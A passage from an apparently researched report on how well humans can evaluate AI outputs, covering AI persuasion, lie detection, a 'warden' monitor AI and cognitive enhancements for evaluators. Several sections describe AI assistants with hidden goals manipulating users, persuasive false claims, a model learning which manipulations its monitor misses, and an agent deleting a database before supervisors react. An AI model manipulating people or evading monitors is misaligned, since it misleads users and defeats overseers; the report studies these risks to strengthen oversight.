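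People were poor at telling whether a debate contained manipulation. They reported bias in 55% of manipulated debates and 49% of the others.

Judges who reported more experience of debating, judging debates or solving mysteries were not reliably more accurate either. However, the study could have missed a real benefit of expertise. Overall accuracy was near 50%, and expertise can't improve a judge's accuracy if the debate contains too little information to identify the culprit. The task was hard because the rival suspect Liu and colleagues chose was the innocent one whom the story's readers had accused most often.

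This objection applies less to the results on manipulation, because a judge who can't solve the case can still refuse to follow a manipulative speaker. People who said they were familiar with the particular technique followed the manipulative side just as often as people who weren't.

Judges who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. But the advantage depended on the story, so telling evaluators to concentrate on physical evidence might not always help. In a case about a stolen necklace, 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In a case about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

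### More persuasive than champion debaters

Current AI systems are better at changing people's opinions than the most skilled humans that researchers have tested against them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with an AI or a person who argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. The table compares the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

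| Human persuader | Change in rating, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it supplied more information. It wrote 294 words per message on average, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. A developer could also limit how much a model writes to defend its answer. This would reduce the model's influence but not remove it, since the coached debaters still changed people's ratings by almost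 10 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the claims were true. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones, and people felt they had learned just as much from them. This is the study's most worrying result for an evaluator, because it suggests that invented facts persuade people who don't look them up about as well as real ones do.

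Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an evaluator records a verdict right after reading the argument, so any mistake will already be in the training data by the time the argument's influence fades.

### Opinions and checkable claims

Someone who changes their mind about whether the UK should adopt a policy hasn't necessarily made an error. The question has no established correct answer, and learning relevant facts may have given them good reason to reconsider. A 13-point shift on an opinion scale therefore doesn't mean that AI would cause 13 more wrong verdicts in every 100. An evaluator usually judges something more definite, such as whether a drug is safe for a child, and can often check it against a source.

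People can be misled even when a question has a definite right answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was clearly better, so nobody had a good reason to pick the other. When a chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people who chose it rose by more than 20 percentage points. When it promoted the worse fund, that share fell by almost 30 percentage points. The chatbot was just as influential when people knew it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers who earned money for steering people had less effect.

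This experiment is closer to an evaluator's task than the political studies, because it measures how often people pick a demonstrably wrong option. But its participants were choosing an investment and had not set out to find mistakes in the chatbot's advice.

Persuasion is much weaker when people aren't paying attention to the argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The researchers note that chatbots can't force users into such conversations, so surveys that assign people to them probably overstate the danger to democracies. Tadepalli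 (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also argues that persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world.

Neither argument is very reassuring about evaluators. Their job is to read the model's case for its answer, so they can't ignore it the way a voter can ignore a chatbot's case for a policy. Their situation is more like the single open conversation than the eight weeks of occasional remarks.

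### Telling lies from truths

Evaluators who suspect deception might trust their sense of whether a reply is honest. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who judged whether strangers were lying, without training or special aids. On average, they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies. If believing a statement counts as approving it, J, the gap between these two rates, is less than 0.1.

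In 19 studies, police officers, psychiatrists, auditors and others whose work exposes them to lies were no more accurate at telling lies from truth than people without such experience who judged the same statements. Education and confidence don't reliably predict accuracy either.

Individual differences in this ability also seem to be tiny. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* describes Bond and DePaulo's later analysis of 247 groups of judges. The reliability of people's scores was only 0.13, on a scale where 0 means that the scores reflect no stable differences in skill and 1 means that they reflect nothing else. This makes any benefit of intelligence hard to detect, because even if intelligence completely determined skill, it would correlate with scores at only √0.13, or about 0.36. But even after correcting for measurement error, Bond and DePaulo found no evidence of meaningful differences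 between judges.

The judges probably did poorly because they had little evidence. *Deceptively simple* cites a review of 158 possible signs of lying, such as a change in vocal pitch. Each was so loosely related to lying that it was almost useless. If liars and honest people behave alike, a more intelligent judge has no better evidence to reason from.

*Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?* (ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney, 2016) argues that people do detect lies when the stakes are high, or when researchers measure unconscious reactions instead of asking for a verdict. Feedback for an AI system consists of deliberate verdicts, so unconscious reactions would help only if they influenced those verdicts. Bond and DePaulo also report that people's accuracy in judging high-stakes lies is within a few points of 50%.

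An evaluator of AI usually reads text without seeing a face, but seeing a face was little help to people in Bond and DePaulo's analysis of lie detection. They judged written transcripts about as accurately as recordings with sound, and did worse with silent video.

More importantly, the judges in these studies had only a brief statement from a stranger and no way to check it. An evaluator with a search engine can look for the pediatric guideline, and doesn't need to know whether the model meant to deceive anyone. The 54% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how well evaluators would catch false claims they can check. It better supports the conclusion that evaluators shouldn't rely on a reply seeming honest.

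### Which evaluators would resist

None of these studies measured whether more intelligent people are harder for an AI to mislead, but some measured related qualities. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. Support for the policies moved by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Telling readers that an AI wrote the argument made no meaningful difference to the shift, largely regardless of their education or knowledge of the topic.

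In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points).

A better reasoner would probably have an advantage when the argument itself is flawed. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, for example, the open-access statistics would not have supported the answer even if they had been real. Quality enhancement could also help people spot a missing step or an argument that assumes its own conclusion.

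Checking an argument's logic won't reveal invented facts, because a valid argument can contain false claims. The evaluator has to look the claims up, and thinking faster would shorten only part of that work. Suppose checking one claim takes two minutes. Checking all 37 claims in a typical AI conversation would take 74 minutes, or 37 minutes for someone who worked twice as fast. Limiting the AI to 12 claims would cut the time to 24 minutes for an ordinary evaluator.

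### A second AI that warns the evaluator

Warnings can make people more resistant to persuasion, but may also make them resist the truth. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. When they read a short warning that the AI was biased against their political party, the conversation changed their minds 28% less. They argued back more and were less receptive, even though the AI was correcting a real mistake.

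Wachowiak and colleagues tested a more specific kind of warning. A second AI, called a warden, reads the conversation and sends the user private advice when it detects manipulation. It can't block messages or decide for the user. Each of the 120 participants made four decisions with an AI assistant, and in two of them the assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate.

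Without a warden, the manipulative assistants got their way 65.4% of the time. With one, they succeeded 30.4% of the time.

| Decision | Fall in manipulative assistant's success, in points |
|---|---|
| Choosing an investment fund | 45 |
| Granting access to files | 39 |
| Choosing a business strategy | 38 |
| Hiring a candidate | 19 (not statistically significant) |

The warden also made people somewhat more suspicious of honest assistants, whose success fell by 8.6 points. In the hiring task, it sometimes misclassified a fair discussion of two candidates as an attempt to steer the user. But it reduced manipulative assistants' success four times as much, so people also became better at telling honest assistants from manipulative ones. If following an assistant counts as approving its advice, J rose by about 0.26.

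Whether a warden improves decisions overall depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose a share w of assistants is manipulative, and the study's average effects apply. The warden then prevents as many bad decisions as it causes when

35.0w = 8.6(1 − w),

which gives a w of about 0.2. If fewer than one assistant in five is manipulative, the warden causes more bad decisions than it prevents. In the study, half of them were.

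This calculation treats every bad decision as equally harmful, so it probably underestimates the warden's value. In the file-access task, people who became too cautious with an honest assistant usually offered it the specific files it needed, which did them little harm. Giving a manipulative assistant access to an entire home directory could do far more damage. False alarms would also do less harm if a warning only sent the answer to a second reviewer.

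The warden was a weaker model than the assistant it monitored, which is encouraging for overseeing systems more capable than their supervisors. In simulations where AI models also played the users, much weaker wardens still reduced manipulation by about 21 points on average, but simulated users may not respond to warnings as people do.

The participants trusted the warden, rating it 3.9 out of 5 on average, so some of them may have deferred to it instead of looking more closely at the assistant's argument. Evaluators who do this will repeat the warden's mistakes. The assistants in this study were instructed to manipulate people but were not trained against the warden. A model trained on the evaluators' verdicts could learn which kinds of manipulation the warden misses.

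## What existing and proposed enhancements change

An enhancement is supposed to change the mind itself, whereas a warden only gives evaluators extra information. No published study appears to have tested whether any enhancement helps people catch errors in AI outputs. The available evidence comes from laboratory tests of attention, memory and problem solving, and from research on schooling. Researchers can use it to identify which limit an enhancement might ease, but not to estimate how many wrong outputs an enhanced evaluator would stop approving.

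### Drugs in rested adults

The most studied drugs are prescription stimulants. Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, which causes excessive sleepiness, and methylphenidate (Ritalin) for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies that gave healthy, rested people a stimulant or a placebo. The table shows how much better people did on the drug, in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as moderate, and "n.s." marks effects that could be due to chance.

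| Function | Modafinil | Methylphenidate |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained attention | −0.13 (n.s.) | 0.42 |
| Selective attention | −0.01 (n.s.) | 0.03 (n.s.) |
| Recall | 0.09 (n.s.) | 0.43 |
| Updating what is held in memory | 0.28 | 0.06 (n.s.) |
| Spatial working memory | 0.21 (n.s.) | −0.14 (n.s.) |
| Holding back a wrong response | 0.27 (n.s.) | 0.27 |
| Switching between tasks | −0.02 (n.s.) | 0.02 (n.s.) |
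| All functions | 0.12 | 0.21 |

An effect of 0.12 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Updating was the only individual function on which modafinil had a significant effect, and that result may be a fluke. It depended on which studies Roberts and colleagues included, and *The efficacy of modafinil as a cognitive enhancer* (2019), which pooled 19 trials, found an overall effect of 0.10 with no reliable difference between functions. Even these small figures may be too high, because Roberts and colleagues left out more than 20 papers that lacked usable data, and many of those reported no effect.

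Methylphenidate's effect on sustained attention looks the most useful for evaluators. If it carried over in full to judging AI outputs, and evaluators' d′ (their ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones) had a standard deviation of 0.5, the drug would raise d′ by 0.42 × 0.5, or 0.21. An evaluator who catches 70% of wrong outputs while rejecting 20% of right ones would then catch about 77% while still rejecting 20% of right ones. With modafinil's overall effect, they would catch about 72%. Both figures are optimistic, because checking an output also requires abilities these tests don't measure.

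Better recall could help someone who is still learning a subject, but it can't supply facts they never learned. There is less evidence that stimulants improve reasoning. Roberts and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which stimulants slightly improved accuracy on tests of processing speed but had no reliable effect on planning or decision making.

Stimulants may help tired people more. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy*, a meta-analysis of studies of sleep-deprived military personnel, found that caffeine improved complex thinking, such as logical reasoning, by 0.54 standard deviations. If evaluators are that tired, a developer could also give them time to sleep.

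### More effort, less method

Some outputs are hard to judge because the evaluator has to search through many possibilities in a sensible order. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested stimulants on a problem that requires this kind of search. Participants saw 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and tried to pick the most valuable set that a knapsack could carry. Twelve items have 4,096 possible combinations, far too many to try one by one in the four minutes allowed.

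The 40 participants, healthy adults aged 18 to 35, each came in four times, at least a week apart. They took methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine (another stimulant) and a placebo, one per visit, in random order. The capsules looked identical, and neither the participants nor the staff knew which was which.

People found the best set about half the time, and the drugs didn't reliably change that. On the drugs, they worked harder but chose sets worth slightly less on average. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. On methylphenidate or dextroamphetamine, they also moved items in or out of the knapsack six or seven more times per problem. With all three drugs, each move gained less value. Their first full knapsack also had fewer items in common with the best one, which suggests they were choosing less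 systematically.

People whose moves gained the most on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, and those whose moves gained the least tended to rise above average. The correlation between a person's result on the placebo and on a drug ranged from −0.21 to −0.55. Chance variation between visits could hide a link between the two results but wouldn't normally reverse it. Scores on standard tests of memory and reaction time did not predict who would benefit.

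A developer that gave stimulants to its best evaluators might therefore make them worse at their work. An evaluator on a stimulant might open more files and run more tests, but with less of a plan. However, the trial tested only one kind of problem and one fairly high dose of each drug. The researchers also did not specify hypotheses in advance, so the reversal in particular needs to be replicated.

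### Feeling sharper than you are

Stimulants can also affect how well people judge their own performance. Baranski and Pigeau (1997) found that modafinil improved sleep-deprived people's performance on mental tasks but also made them overestimate it, especially two to four hours after a dose. An overconfident evaluator may stop checking an AI's work too soon.

In *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* (2025), Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues kept 11 military student pilots awake on two nights at least ten days apart, once with modafinil and once with a placebo. Modafinil improved the pilots' performance on a reaction-time test at 2 and 4 a.m., but their ratings of their own performance matched their actual reaction times only on the placebo. The evidence for rested people is weaker. An earlier study cited in the paper found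 only a trend toward mild overconfidence.

Carro and colleagues gave confident people's votes more weight. If some team members took modafinil and became overconfident, this weighting could make the team's verdicts worse.

### Training and brain stimulation

Practice makes people better at what they practice, but companies that sell brain training promise that memory exercises or special games will improve thinking in general. *Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) reports an analysis that combined 14 meta-analyses, covering almost 22,000 people who trained with memory tasks, video games, music, chess or games involving physical exercise.

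Training improved performance on closely related tasks. The average gain on loosely related tasks was 0.12 standard deviations, and it fell to zero when the analysis corrected for unpublished results and included only studies whose comparison group also did some activity, which guards against placebo effects. A group of 48 researchers in the field is more optimistic, and some researchers argue that programs differ too much to be analyzed together. Gobet and Sala reply that results vary between programs no more than expected by chance.

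Some researchers have tried to increase the benefits of training by passing a weak electric current through electrodes on the scalp. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory*, combined 23 trials in which everyone trained but only some received real stimulation. Stimulation added 0.42 standard deviations on practiced tasks and 0.13 on other working-memory tasks. The smaller effect could be due to chance, but so could the gap between the two, so the trials don't prove that the benefit is limited to practiced tasks. The reviewers also rated only 1 of 40 sets of results as having a low risk of bias. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that tests of whether stimulation helps people stay attentive have also had mixed results.

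Practice at finding errors in AI outputs is a safer choice for an evaluator than memory exercises, because it trains the task itself. The practice should cover many kinds of error, since someone who has learned to spot invented citations may be no better at noticing a dangerous drug.

### What a year of schooling adds

Schooling has stronger evidence behind it than any other enhancement in use. Researchers usually measure its effect in IQ points, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* cites a meta-analysis of 42 data sets and more than 600,000 people that found a gain of roughly 1 to 5 points for each extra year of schooling.

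The gain depends on when the extra year comes. According to *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, the same meta-analysis estimated 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic education and 1.20 for an extra year of higher education. The first two figures come from natural experiments. For instance, two children born a few weeks apart may start school a year apart because their birthdays fall on either side of a cut-off date. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a study that used this reform to estimate a gain of 3.7 points per year among young men.

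Evaluators are adults, so the figure for higher education matters most for them, but it is also the least certain. It comes from studies that compare people who took different amounts of higher education and adjust for an earlier test score. A single test measures ability imperfectly, so the adjustment can miss part of the advantage that students already had, which then looks like an effect of their education. The true effect could be zero. Even at 1.20 points a year, a four-year degree would add only about 5 points.

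Schooling may also raise test scores by teaching narrower skills that the tests reward, rather than by improving reasoning in general. A degree probably helps an evaluator more through the knowledge it provides than through better general reasoning, as the specialists' lead on the GPQA questions suggests.

### Choosing among embryos

People going through in vitro fertilization can have several embryos tested and implant the one with the highest genetic score for intelligence. This score adds up the small statistical effects of many genetic variants. In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022), a study of 6,567 children aged 9 to 11, a child whose genetic score was one standard deviation higher did about 0.10 standard deviations better on cognitive tests. Two years of schooling had a larger effect than genetic differences measured this way.

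The expected gain from choosing the top-scoring embryo, compared with picking one at random, is roughly

15 × r × E / √2 IQ points.

Here r is how many standard deviations intelligence rises for each standard deviation of the genetic score. E is how far above average the highest of several random draws from a bell curve is expected to be, which is 1.16 standard deviations for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. Dividing by √2 accounts for embryos from the same parents differing less than unrelated people do.

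| r | Gain from five embryos | Gain from ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (close to the result of Judd and colleagues) | 1.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 0.3 | 3.7 points | 4.9 points |
| 0.4 | 4.9 points | 6.5 points |

The right value of r is open to dispute. Larger genetic studies can produce better scores, and short tests of children understate r because they measure intelligence imprecisely. But a score may predict intelligence partly because parents who carry certain variants also raise their children differently, and that part of the prediction doesn't help anyone choose between embryos that would grow up in the same home. Scores also tend to predict less well in populations unlike the one that supplied the data. Whatever the value of r, the top-scoring embryo may not lead to a birth, and the parents would then have to use a lower-scoring one.

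Embryo selection would come too late to help people oversee the AI systems now in development, however large the gain. A child born from an embryo chosen in early 2027 would turn 22 in late 2049 and would still have to learn a field well enough to judge work in it.

### Connecting brains to computers

The best-known brain implants restore lost abilities but don't yet add new ones. Neuralink, which places electrodes in the brain, received permission in November 2026 for a larger trial of its device. According to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026), the trial will test whether the implant lets people with ALS, a disease that causes paralysis, control a computer by thought. More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's earlier work.

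Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which summarizes Neuralink's own posts, reports that several users control a cursor at 8 to 10 bits per second, about as well as an able-bodied person with a mouse. This is a major gain for someone who is paralyzed, but it would hardly help an able-bodied evaluator. A rating on a seven-point scale contains at most 2.8 bits (log₂ 7), so entering it at 8 bits per second takes about a third of a second. Evaluators spend nearly all their time deciding on the rating.

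Research on interfaces that only read brain signals is closer to the problem an evaluator faces. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), people chose between two options in a simulated drone surveillance task while an AI gave them cues, some of them wrong. Scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity, and software used the activity before each response to estimate how likely the person was to be right. The researchers later used these recordings to simulate teams of eight and compared ways of combining each team's choices. The table shows accuracy when poor visibility made the task hard.

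| Method | AI's cue was wrong | All cues |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.6% | 89.4% |
| Votes weighted by stated confidence | 54.4% | 91.1% |
| Votes weighted by brain signals | 68.3% | 91.4% |
| Votes weighted by both | 63.2% | 93.3% |
| Best individual | 82.6% | 91.0% |

A wrong cue caused a systematic error. Weighting people's votes by their brain signals reduced this error because the votes of those who were more likely to be right counted for more.

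The interface did not improve anyone's own judgment, however, and the best individual still beat the weighted team when the cue was wrong. The teams were simulated, so nobody has shown that the method works while people are making decisions together. Under high workload, the software relied mostly on signals from visual processing. It might therefore work for spotting a target but not for judging a long argument, where the evaluator may read every word and still miss the flaw.

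### Copying a brain

Emulation is much further from practical use. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a model of a fruit fly's brain to a simulated body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the model covers more than 125,000 neurons, and the virtual fly produced several kinds of behavior. The brain model drew on earlier published research. The link to the body was new, but Eon had not released it when the article appeared. The simulated fly also cannot form memories, because the model has no rules for changing the connections between its neurons (Nexithon Technologies, *The Fly in the Machine*, 2026).

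Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a brain emulation is accurate. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained a neural network to translate signals between them. The simulated fly walked much like a real one, even though the wiring came from an animal without legs. Similarly, an emulation of a person could talk fluently and still be a poor copy, so researchers would have to test its judgment directly.

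SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a larger simulation, a model of the mouse cortex with nearly 10 million neurons. It was built from databases of cell types and connections, not copied from one mouse's brain. Copying a mouse's brain would require a map of how all of its roughly 70 million neurons connect. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that new methods could produce this map in about five years for $100 million, and expects a human emulation to take decades. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 1,000 times as many as a mouse's. No emulation has yet learned a new skill, read a sentence, or judged an AI's answer.

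### A trial with evaluators

Researchers could already test drugs and brain stimulation on people who evaluate AI outputs. The trial by Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues is a good template. Each evaluator would work on several days at least a week apart, taking the drug on some days and a placebo on others, in random order.

Evaluators in an enhancement trial shouldn't know which treatment they received, because believing they were enhanced could change their behavior. HIIT's *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk taking* describes research in which people took more risks when they believed a sham device had enhanced them. Stimulants can have noticeable effects, so researchers should also ask evaluators to guess which treatment they had, to check whether the blinding worked.

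The evaluators would judge a mix of correct outputs and outputs with planted errors, with each error targeting a particular human limit. A reply could depend on an obscure fact, name a dangerous drug in plain view, contain a faulty inference, appeal to a common misconception or cite an invented guideline. Evaluators would see different outputs each day, and the researchers would rotate the sets so that no treatment got the easier ones. The researchers could also include natural errors that had fooled earlier evaluators, because planted ones may be easier to spot.

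The main outcome would be the false-approval rate for each kind of error, reported with the share of correct outputs approved, as in a replay test. Recording evaluators' confidence would show whether they became more confident without becoming more accurate.

Suppose evaluators approve 30% of wrong outputs on the placebo, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 25%. If each evaluator judges m wrong outputs under each treatment, and the drug's true effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the trial needs about

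7.84 × [(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75)/m + 0.05²] / 0.05²

people. With 40 wrong outputs per treatment, that is 39 people, about as many as took part in the knapsack experiment. But if those 40 outputs include only eight of each kind of error, detecting the same fall for one kind takes about 164 people. A small trial could therefore show that a drug helps overall without showing which limit it eased.

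Existing evidence suggests that in such a trial, methylphenidate would be most likely to help evaluators catch errors in plain view, especially late in a session. It would probably do little to help them judge an unfamiliar fact or spot an invented guideline, and it could make some people worse at problems that need a systematic search. Another group could take the placebo and use a checklist or take regular breaks, so that researchers could compare the drug with aids that need no prescription.

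## Faster evaluators or better ones

Existing enhancements change people too little to show how a large enhancement would affect an evaluator. Its effect would depend partly on whether it made the evaluator think faster or better.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The Effective Altruism Forum's entries *Speed superintelligence* and *Quality superintelligence* summarize his definitions. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on the chapter that contains these definitions, adds that a quality superintelligence could do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do work that other animals can't.

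An evaluator might benefit from far smaller changes. A reviewer with speed enhancement might get through a 20-page proof in ten minutes instead of two hours. A reviewer with quality enhancement might still need two hours but notice that the proof omits a case they would never have thought of before.

A faster reviewer can look like a better one. Someone who works quickly and uses the spare time to check everything twice will make fewer slips and may seem more intelligent. A developer can test for this by giving ordinary reviewers as much time as they want. If they then do as well as the enhanced reviewer, the enhancement added only speed.

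### A thousand years of dog thought

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted that speed alone would achieve much. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-level mind that merely runs faster. He asked readers to imagine speeding up a dog's mind enormously: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He thought the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

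If some AI outputs are as far beyond people as quantum theory is beyond a dog, a faster evaluator will only fail sooner.

The physicist David Deutsch thinks no idea is beyond human understanding. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes the argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. If an idea exceeds the brain's capacity only because the brain lacks speed or memory, people can make up for that with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. Claiming that no such aid could ever help means claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch compares to believing in the supernatural. He thinks humans became "universal explainers" in a single jump, and that an artificial mind would make the same jump and go no further. On this view, dogs are a poor guide to human limits because they never made the jump.

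Deutsch also relies on a result about computers. In an article on the Oxford Martin School's website, he explains that a general-purpose computer can in principle emulate anything physical objects do, given enough time and memory. A brain is a physical object, so a computer could emulate the most brilliant brain imaginable. A person with a pencil could carry out the same steps by hand.

Critics reply that Deutsch's argument doesn't show how well anyone would perform. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) points out that two computers can both be universal in theory while one is far less capable, because real machines have limited memory and speed. In a discussion of Deutsch's argument, one commenter similarly said that limited memory in effect limits which theories a person can entertain. Another replied that people can create more memory whenever they need it. Notes do add memory,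 but an evaluator still has to bring the relevant parts together in their head to see how they conflict.

A person can also carry out a calculation without understanding it. They could spend years following instructions on paper and reach the right result, yet be unable to explain it or to notice if it were wrong.

A task that is possible in principle may take too long to be practical. A language model with 7 billion parameters, about the size of those in Wen and colleagues' experiment, does roughly 14 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. A person who did one operation every ten seconds without stopping would need about 4,400 years. A mind a thousand times as fast would need more than four years, and would still not know why the model produced that token.

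The argument about pencil and paper also assumes that somebody has already worked out which steps to follow. An evaluator who hasn't thought of the case missing from a proof has no instructions for finding it. Deutsch would answer that people come up with new ideas, and that somebody would eventually think of the missing case. He may be right, but evaluators have limited time to reach a verdict, and the value of their feedback depends on how many errors they catch in that time.

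### A ceiling and a pace

A simple formula shows how speed and quality differ when time is limited. Suppose the chance that an evaluator catches an error is

q(1 − e^(−t/T)),

where t is the number of minutes they spend. The ceiling, q, is the share of errors they would catch with unlimited time. T measures how slowly they work: after T minutes, they have caught about 63% of the errors they are ever going to catch. Speed enhancement lowers T, and quality enhancement raises q.

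Take an ordinary evaluator with a ceiling of 0.6 and a T of 10 minutes.

| Evaluator | After 10 minutes | After 30 minutes | With no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (q = 0.6, T = 10) | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Ten times as fast (q = 0.6, T = 1) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Higher ceiling (q = 0.9, T = 10) | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With ten minutes per output, the faster evaluator does slightly better than the one with the higher ceiling. With thirty minutes, speed adds almost nothing, because the ordinary evaluator already catches nearly everything they can. The two enhancements are equally useful when the time limit is 10 × ln 3, or about 11 minutes.

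These numbers are invented, and the formula is only an illustration. It ignores correct outputs that evaluators wrongly reject and treats speed and quality as independent, though a more intelligent evaluator would probably also find many errors sooner. But it shows what a developer should measure before paying for faster or better evaluators.

A developer could estimate the ceiling by testing similar evaluators with two time limits, one twice as long as the other. If they catch a share c₁ of errors with the shorter limit and c₂ with the longer one, the formula gives

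q = c₁² / (2c₁ − c₂).

For example, if evaluators catch 38% in ten minutes and 52% in twenty, the ceiling q is 0.38²/(0.76 − 0.52), or about 0.60. Small measurement errors change this estimate a lot. If the second figure were 55%, q would be 0.69. A group with no time limit gives a more reliable estimate, because it doesn't depend on the shape of the curve.

### A thousand outputs by Friday

Faster evaluators help when there is too much to check. One person who spends ten minutes on each of 1,000 outputs needs about 21 eight-hour days. Someone who worked ten times as fast would finish in just over two days.

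Ten ordinary people could evaluate as much as one person working ten times as fast. They would also make different mistakes, so a vote among several of them on the same output could remove some of the random errors. One fast person who judges an output ten times is likely to have the same blind spots each time.

Bostrom's book calls the alternative to speed a collective superintelligence, which is made up of many smaller intellects working together. According to *Superintelligence 5*, it does best on tasks that people can split into parts and work on at the same time. *Superintelligence 5* also gives the example of finding a single fact on the internet. A person ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel are only a bit quicker than one.

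A thousand separate chatbot replies are easier to divide among reviewers than one long proof, because a reviewer who reads only chapter nine may not know what chapter two assumed. Adding reviewers is also a poor substitute for speed when someone has to stop an AI agent before it does something irreversible. If the agent deletes a database five seconds after announcing its plan, ten ordinary supervisors are no faster than one. A developer can avoid this problem by making the agent wait for approval, but every wait slows the agent down.

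### Extra time in exams

Extra time raised scores on a reasoning test only slightly in one large study, which suggests that speed is a poor substitute for ability. *Effect of Extra Time on GRE Quantitative and Verbal Scores* (Hessinger, Bridgeman and Cline, 2003) reports an experiment with 15,948 people taking the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Everyone took the normal test plus an extra verbal or quantitative section, for which they had either the standard time or one and a half times as long. The extra time raised verbal and quantitative scores by about seven points each, on a scale from 200 to 800.

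The gain was small partly because the exam's designers wanted to measure reasoning, with speed playing at most a minor role, and so had presumably given most examinees enough time already. In the catching formula, these examinees would be close to their ceilings.

On other tasks, more time makes a clearer difference. Powers and Fowles (1997), in *Effects of Applying Different Time Limits to a Proposed GRE Writing Test*, had about 300 prospective graduate students write one essay in 40 minutes and another in 60. The 60-minute essays were significantly better on average. People who called themselves slow writers benefited no more from the extra time than those who called themselves fast.

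*Extra time in assessments* (Cuff, Keys and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 studies for Ofqual, England's exams regulator. Most of the studies found that extra time helped at least some students. In the few where it helped nobody, the normal time limit seemed to have been generous. The review concludes that extra time can make up for slow work but can't supply knowledge or understanding that a student lacks.

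The studies disagree about who gains most from extra time. On the GRE's quantitative section, people with lower ability gained slightly more. In an SAT study, 50% more time raised the scores of middle- and high-ability students but barely helped lower-ability students. The researchers suggested that lower-scoring students may not have known how to answer the questions they had left. Both results fit the idea of a ceiling, in which extra time helps people who could still answer more questions, and the test and its time limit determine who those people are.

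A few studies found that students did worse with extra time, perhaps because they changed right answers to wrong ones. An evaluator with extra time might likewise reverse a correct rejection.

Most of this research comes from the United States and covers English or mathematics. It also tests how well people answer questions, which is a different task from finding mistakes in someone else's answer.

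### Fast and slow chess

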